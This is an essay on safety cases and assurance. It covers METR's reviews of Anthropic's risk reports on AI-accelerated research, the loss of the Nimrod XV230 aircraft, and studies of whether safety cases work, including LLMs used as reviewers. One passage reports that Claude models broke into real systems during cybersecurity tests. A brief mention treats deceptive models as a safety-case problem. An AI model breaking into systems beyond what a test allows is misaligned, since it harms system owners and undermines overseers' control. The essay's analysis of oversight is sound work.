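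The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, and it concerns safety as well as profit, since many people fear a faster race. But the redactions leave readers with little means of judging how METR reached its conclusions. The evaluators add that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes its absence more serious, because another expert might have interpreted it differently.

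METR had two rights that made the redactions less damaging. It could say whether Anthropic had removed anything, and whether its own findings depended heavily on the missing material. It used these rights to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers who know that evidence is missing can lower their confidence accordingly.

On the same day, METR reviewed Anthropic's August claims about automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the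 research, and it must be plausible that AI is the cause.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a dispute over a small difference in how Anthropic reported the speed-up from AI. In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up but put it at less than double. In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and judged this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

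METR was right about the wording. Nobody can measure research speed to within 2%, so an estimate of 1.97 is almost no evidence about which side of the threshold the company is on. The public sentence summarised the central estimate fairly, but it made an uncertain judgement about the threshold sound settled. The council would have the same complaint if the shuttle company reported "below one collision per million kilometres" based on an estimate of 0.98 with wide error bars.

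In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't on the project and hadn't seen the redacted material, thinks Anthropic had already met it. She bases this view on her colleagues' public report and Anthropic's policy, so it isn't a second independent finding.

### Is METR independent enough?

Readers who can't see the evidence have to decide how far to trust METR. When Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies, he named METR as an example and compared the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR isn't independent, is understaffed, and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw.

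Gyges questions METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties, such as having lived with or dated the people they audit, would have to step aside. METR is more independent financially. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data. METR also receives access and free model use from other developers it evaluates.

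METR's reviews are some evidence of its independence, but less than they first appear to be. METR has published criticism that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, including the miscounted survey answer and the phrase "far from adequate". It has also accepted the company's conclusion that risk was low in October 2025 and in May, October and November 2026. An honest reviewer would produce that pattern if the risk was low, but so might a reviewer who felt free to criticise an argument but hesitated to tell friends that their product was dangerous. The finding about the threshold is more informative, because METR disagreed with what Anthropic had told the public about a consequential fact.

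The staffing objection is partly right. Two and a half people for 11 weeks is about half a year of one person's work, which is enough to study one question at a very large company but not to oversee everything the company does. The October review, which relied on a single document, was even more limited.

Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor for asking awkward questions, but Anthropic granted METR's access and sets much of its terms. A company that treats its reviewers well this year may not do so after a bad finding, and more courtesy on either side won't prevent that. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, can request an outside review of the risk report. Mowshowitz notes that it hadn't done so and thinks it should. A reviewer working for the trust wouldn't owe the job to the managers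 whose claims were under review, but only a regulator could guarantee access.

Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators in October 2026. METR had already agreed to the misalignment review, so Jurkovic and colleagues worked without the information described in the announcement, and they expect different terms in future. More access will help with the thin evidence behind that review. But the November assessment had far more access than the October review and ended with far more redactions, so widening access doesn't settle how much reviewers may publish.

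Redactions also depend on the subject. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. November was probably different because competitors would want evidence about research speed. If so, outside reviewers will find it hardest to publish their reasons on the questions where AI developers compete most.

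Preparing for an outside review can lead a developer to find its own mistakes, a benefit that doesn't depend on the reviewer's independence. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 test transcripts and in July 2026 disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the scan had missed and that METR had not yet read. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

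### Why so few developers make a full case

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines call safety cases an aspiration, which is a weak commitment because nobody can show that a company has broken it. METR could find the miscounted survey answer only because Anthropic had offered a survey as evidence. A developer that publishes test results without an overall argument gives reviewers less to disagree with, so it may look more careful than one that publishes its reasoning. The criticism of Anthropic's report should therefore not count as evidence that its models are more dangerous than OpenAI's.

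In March 2026, safety engineers at the University of York argued that AI researchers who write about safety cases for alignment draw on older industries' practice, but that their work has significant limitations when judged by that practice. The engineers used an example about deceptive models and dangerous weapons to show how the older methods could help. Those methods were mostly developed for machines that fail by accident, so deception is hard for them to address.

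An engineer from one of those industries would probably start with Claim 7 of Anthropic's report and ask how the company searched for other pathways, who took part, and what they considered and rejected. Without a record of that search, a reviewer can check for missing pathways only by trying to think of a ninth.

Barrett and colleagues, whose 2025 study distinguished the probability in a claim from confidence in the argument, examined a case of this kind, an *inability argument* about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. An inability argument says that a model is safe because it can't do the harmful thing. Following Bloomfield and Rushby's method, they broke the argument down and tried to quantify confidence in the lowest-level claims.

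Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to produce numerical estimates for a safety case, because each estimate is a person's judgement that someone else may not be able to reproduce. They tried a version of the Delphi method, in which several experts give estimates, see one another's reasons and revise their figures. All their experts were language models, which makes the procedure easy to repeat and leaves a written record of the reasons. The answers can still be wrong, because models trained on similar text can share the same mistake. The researchers nevertheless thought the attempt was worthwhile, because producing a number can improve the safety case even if nobody should rely on the number.

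Inability arguments also go out of date. When Barrett and colleagues wrote in early 2025, a developer could still hope to argue that its best model lacked the skill to do serious damage in a cyberattack. The four break-ins that Anthropic had disclosed by September 2026 made that argument much harder to defend. Attaching a confidence figure to it would not have shown when it would stop being true. In October, METR agreed that Anthropic's risk was low, and it relied mainly on another inability argument.

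## Does assurance make systems safer?

METR's reviews led Anthropic to correct several claims, but a more accurate report doesn't by itself make a model safer. The shuttle company will spend months on its safety case and pay for a reviewer, and the council wants to know whether fewer people will get hurt as a result.

The most direct evidence that assurance makes systems safer would be fewer accidents than under some other set of rules. Failing that, engineers could show that writing the safety case led them to dangerous flaws before anyone used the system. This counts only if their other work would have missed those flaws and someone then fixed them. Researchers could also check whether safety cases lead approval authorities to reject more of the dangerous systems without rejecting more of the safe ones.

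Software standards raise the same question. Graydon and Holloway's *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* describes a 2014 workshop where participants tried to define what it means for a standard to "work". A standard might limit the uncertainty about what the software will do, prevent particular mistakes, make developers more competent, or give certifiers a way to demand improvements. It could succeed in one way and fail in the others. For example, a standard that is expensive to follow might keep careless firms out of the market even if none of the documents it requires exposed a fault.

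### Why accident counts can't settle it

Suppose safety cases halve the rate of injury collisions for town shuttles, from one per million kilometres to 0.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with the usual statistical test, researchers would need about 47 million km of driving with safety cases and the same distance without. If each town ran one shuttle for 40,000 km a year, the study would need roughly 1,200 towns in each group for a year. Detecting a smaller benefit would take many more. Habli and colleagues also doubt that senior managers would ever pay to assure the same system twice in different ways.

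Comparing whole industries avoids the cost, but the results are hard to interpret. Airliner software has an excellent safety record and its developers follow a strict standard, but Graydon and Holloway point out that having careful developers might explain both. Several participants in their workshop thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. Comparisons are also difficult because standards change over the years and some assessors are more lenient than others.

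Comparing one industry before and after a reform can also mislead, because governments usually tighten the rules after a disaster, and the following year is likely to be better whatever they do. Governments also tend to change several things at once. After the Royal Air Force lost an aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, ministers created a military aviation authority, changed how the Ministry of Defence managed airworthiness, and revised its relationship with industry, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). If military flying then became safer, nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from better safety cases.

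### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod patrol plane XV230 had a safety case. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The Nimrod's cross-feed duct carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. According to SPE, an engineering society, the duct ran through the bottom of a bay beside a fuel tank, close to fuel pipes. Haddon-Cave told the "Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference that fuel there could touch 400-degree pipes at any time.

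Designers had created the danger in three steps. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace connected another hot-air system to it in about 1979 and made the air-to-air refuelling equipment permanent in about 1989. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel most probably overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on the hot duct.

The safety case was the best chance to find this. Work on the Nimrod's began in April 2001, and British regulations required one for military aircraft from September 2002. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

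The engineers listed the fire hazard as number H73, but BAE Systems, the company that analysed the hazards, never properly assessed it. BAE left H73 "open", meaning that work on it was unfinished, and "unclassified", meaning that it had no risk rating. The ministry's project team later rated it "tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's former leader told the inquest that the chance of an explosion in the bay had been rated "improbable" and that a higher rating would have led to further action.

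Haddon-Cave blamed all three organisations involved. The table follows his executive summary, which Parallel Project Training reprints.

| Organisation | Its job | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BAE Systems, the developer | Find and assess the hazards | It left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and deliberately didn't disclose the scale of this when it handed over the work in 2004 |
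| The ministry's project team, the customer | Check BAE's work and deal with the remaining risks | It put a relatively junior person in charge without enough supervision, didn't read the reports carefully, and rated the fire risk tolerable on inadequate grounds |
| QinetiQ, the independent adviser | Advise the customer and check the work | It sent someone poorly briefed to the main handover meeting, and signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports |

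Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This was a poor inference, even if safety is judged only by counting past flights. When work on the safety case began in 2001, Nimrods had flown for only about 12 years with the permanent refuelling equipment, the most likely source of the fuel. The RAF then used them heavily over Afghanistan and Iraq, which made past flying an even weaker guide to the risk.

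In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". The safety case would not be finished for another four months, so the project team could have reopened H73.

Financial pressure and reorganisation made all this more likely. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes how the part of the ministry that supported aircraft in service had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years. Haddon-Cave found that financial targets had displaced airworthiness as the priority.

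### Was the method at fault?

Haddon-Cave judged that the three organisations would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident if they had written the safety case with proper skill and care. On this view, most of the failures were departures from the method. An adviser signed reports without reading them, which the method does not call for, and the project team broke its own safety plan.

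But some of the trouble came from how people used safety cases more generally. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that Haddon-Cave called the work "archaeological" because the people doing it dug up old design documents instead of analysing the aircraft afresh. People who set out to show that an old aircraft is safe can easily do this, since they will find reassurance in the old documents. Leveson's worry about confirmation bias was justified in this case.

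Judging a method only by what happens when everyone applies it well is also too generous. Similarly, a drug trial that counts only the patients who took every dose shows what the drug can do, but a health service also needs to know what happens to everyone who is prescribed it. A government that requires safety cases will get some careless ones, and these can do harm by making people feel that somebody has checked. BAE's assurances had this effect on both the customer and the adviser at the 2004 handover.

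Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but change them. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, he proposed that the ministry write its own, keep them short and easy to understand, and call them "Risk Cases" so that nobody starts by assuming the system is safe. The proposals are sensible, especially bringing the work in-house, because the customer had "outsourced its thinking". But one disaster can't show how well the changes would work. It also can't show how often safety cases succeed, because inquiries are held only after something goes wrong.

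### What engineers say about safety cases

Some companies report finding flaws by preparing assurance cases. BlackBerry QNX says that preparing one uncovered more than twenty things that earlier work had missed. For example, programmers ran an error-checking tool on their code when they first submitted it for review, but didn't always publish new results when reviewers asked for changes. Some had been uneasy about this, but it hadn't seemed serious enough to report until someone working on the assurance case asked.

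This is better evidence than a general statement that safety cases are useful, because it identifies a gap that somebody could then close. But another team might have found the same gap by spending an afternoon asking programmers what worried them.

NASA paid for a broader study, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017), based on a literature review and interviews with practitioners. Habli and colleagues list seven claims from this work, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better, and make it clearer who is responsible for what.

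None of the seven claims is that assurance cases reduce the number of people hurt. The first, that assurance cases are "successful where suitable", would be hard to refute, because a supporter could say after any failure that the system wasn't suitable. Habli and colleagues also note that the literature behind the study contained very little systematic research, so the claims mostly reflect what people in the field believe.

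In *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) interviewed nine practitioners, including developers, safety analysts, researchers and two assessors from a US federal agency. They had invited 45 people, found through personal contacts and industry events. After interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, the participants rated the benefits of assurance cases from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important).

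| Benefit | Average rating | People who raised it in interviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helps developers and assessors communicate | 3.86 | 7 |
| Gives a framework for thinking about safety | 3.86 | 3 |
| Fills the gap where no rules exist for a new system | 3.71 | 2 |
| Easy to engage with | 3.14 | 4 |

The study was less precise than its decimals suggest. All four averages are possible with seven respondents, but none is possible with nine. With seven, one person answering one point higher would raise an average from 3.71 to 3.86. The sample also probably favours people who like safety cases, since 36 of those invited didn't take part.

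The complaints are more informative, because these people had little reason to exaggerate them. They rated the difficulty of navigating large cases as the most important problem. They also struggled to keep cases up to date as the software changed, and said that writing a good case takes skills few people have. Some worried that a manufacturer could leave out an inconvenient danger.

There is also some evidence about how assurance affects decisions. Reinhardt (2013), in *Safety Assurance of Aviation Systems*, reviewed past Australian military aviation projects and found that weaknesses in the assurance methods of the time contributed to delays and left risks unresolved. These problems arose particularly when officials had to decide what missing evidence meant for the risk, a judgment that a good argument should help them make.

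### What a better study would look like

*Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases* (Graydon, 2020) narrows the broad claims into ones that researchers could test, in the form "this kind of argument gives this person more of this benefit than that alternative". Habli and colleagues think this form leaves out the most important variables, which are the type of system and the setting in which people build it.

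One proposed study would compare three ways of assuring aircraft software: a structured safety case, a detailed list of hazards, and the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to see whether any of the three helped engineers better understand how the software could contribute to an accident. They would then count safety incidents over five years of operation.

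Habli and colleagues guess that a clearer argument might make hardly any difference for conventional wheel-braking software, which engineers already know how to build, but might reduce incidents for software that taxis an aircraft without a pilot. If so, an average over both would be misleading. They admit the study would be expensive and industry might not pay for it, so they suggest starting by closely observing single projects.

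An experiment on reviewers would be much cheaper. Researchers could take the shuttle's safety case, plant flaws in it, and give all the reviewers the evidence but only half of them the structured argument. If the argument raised the chance of spotting a flaw from 40% to 60%, about 95 reviewers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if each looked for only one flaw. Rae suggested similar experiments in 2014, but Habli and colleagues still listed the lack of controlled studies as an obstacle about six years later.

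Such an experiment would test only part of what matters, because a reviewer who finds a planted arithmetic error may still miss a hazard such as the cycle lane beside the shuttle's doors.

### Testing AI as a reviewer

In 2025, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four published assurance cases. Each model judged whether a reader could follow the argument, whether its structure was correct, whether it was complete and unambiguous, and whether it was convincing. The researchers used three kinds of prompt and ran each combination five times, which gave 960 reviews.

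In the table, 1 is the best score and 5 the worst. The models gave the first set of ratings, and one of the researchers rated informativeness and coherence.

| What was measured | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Quality of the assurance cases, according to the models | Averages from 2.5 to 3.75 |
| Agreement between the models (1 is complete, 0 is what chance would give) | −0.16 to 0.15, and below zero in 9 of 12 comparisons |
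| Informativeness of the reviews, with basic prompts | 2.65 to 3.65 |
| Informativeness, with step-by-step instructions | 1.1 to 2.05 |
| Coherence, with step-by-step instructions | About 2 for three models, about 3 for GPT-4o |

All the models gave the cases middling ratings on average, but they differed on which cases they rated higher. The measure of agreement is strict, because it treats a 2 and a 3 as being as far apart as a 1 and a 5. Even so, the council couldn't use such ratings as a pass mark, because the result would depend on which model it used.

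Step-by-step instructions led to much higher scores for how informative the reviews were, but those scores measure how well a model explained its findings, and a model can give a good explanation of a fault that doesn't exist. The researchers had no complete list of the real faults, so they couldn't calculate what share of them the models found.

They did know about a few flaws. Two of the cases used the same label for different parts, and one left some claims unsupported to save space. The models sometimes failed to list all the repeated labels, even when prompted to, and sometimes referred to parts of a case that didn't exist. But DeepSeek-R1 found that a safety case for a medical pump contained nothing to support its claim that overdoses had been dealt with.

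H73 was such a gap, a listed danger that nobody had shown to be under control. A model could search a long safety case for these gaps in minutes, which would help when human reviewers haven't read it. To find out how much current models miss, researchers would need to plant faults in safety cases themselves.

Using AI to write the safety case is riskier. In slides on whether AI would do better than people, Bloomfield (2025) distinguishes between engineers who produce good cases because they struggle and those who do so despite struggling. If the struggle teaches engineers how their system can fail, having a model write the case removes much of the benefit, but if the struggle is mostly formatting and cross-referencing, the model frees them for more useful work. Habli and colleagues raise the same possibility about automation in general. The programmers at BlackBerry QNX suggest that at least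 some of the benefit comes from people talking to each other, so the shuttle company should probably let AI check its case before letting AI write one.

### The case for prescriptive standards

The best argument for prescriptive standards is the clean record of airliner software developed under DO-178C. No safety case regime has evidence as clear. A prescriptive standard also depends less on the skill of whoever writes the safety argument, and two assessors can more easily agree on whether a developer has completed a fixed list of tasks.

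Nimrod also supports this argument. The former project leader called putting fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe a "fundamental design flaw". An inspector with a one-line rule against that arrangement could have found the problem by looking in the bay, without reading a safety case. Someone would have had to write the rule and apply it to an aircraft from 1969, but that would have been less work than four years of analysis.

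Nobody knows quite why DO-178C works. In *Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments*, Rushby says that this makes it difficult to predict what will happen when aircraft become more autonomous. Graydon and Holloway worry that a harmless-looking change in practice could remove whatever has been keeping the software safe. Rushby also notes that the last major revision took ten years. An AI developer that releases several models a year can't wait that long for a revised standard.

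A standard can also cover too little. Graydon and Holloway give the example of electronic stability control, which helps a driver control a skidding car. The car standard ISO 26262 sets requirements for building it properly, but the manufacturer's decision whether to include it at all might matter more for safety. A safety case for the whole car lets a reviewer ask about that decision.

The strongest argument for safety cases is that they let people examine dangers that no rule covers yet. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) argues that they should also influence the design and later decisions, instead of just documenting a finished system. It demonstrates its method on a simple infusion pump, but this example doesn't show whether the method prevents accidents.

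### Using both

The choice is less stark in practice, because a standard can itself require a safety case. NASA (2025) now describes a framework that combines the agency's detailed software requirements with an assurance case that each space programme develops and updates as it changes. British defence guidance offers a rule of thumb called the McDermid Square, after the safety engineer John McDermid. Under this rule, the less familiar the problem and the solution are, the more argument, evidence and independent checking a project needs.

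For the shuttle, that means fixed rules for the brakes, doors and wiring, and a full argument for the vision software. The council could add a few fixed rules about the safety case itself. For example, no hazard may be open or unclassified when the company asks for approval, and the reviewer must state in writing which documents she has read. Those two rules would add almost no work, and would have made it much harder to sign off the Nimrod's safety case.

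Combining the approaches costs more, and money spent on documents can't pay for a better sensor. The council could find out whether the extra spending is worthwhile by asking the company to record how it discovers each serious flaw: through a required test, while writing the argument, from the reviewer, or after an incident on the road. One shuttle would produce too few entries to support firm conclusions, but a few hundred towns keeping the same record would soon have better evidence than the interviews provide.
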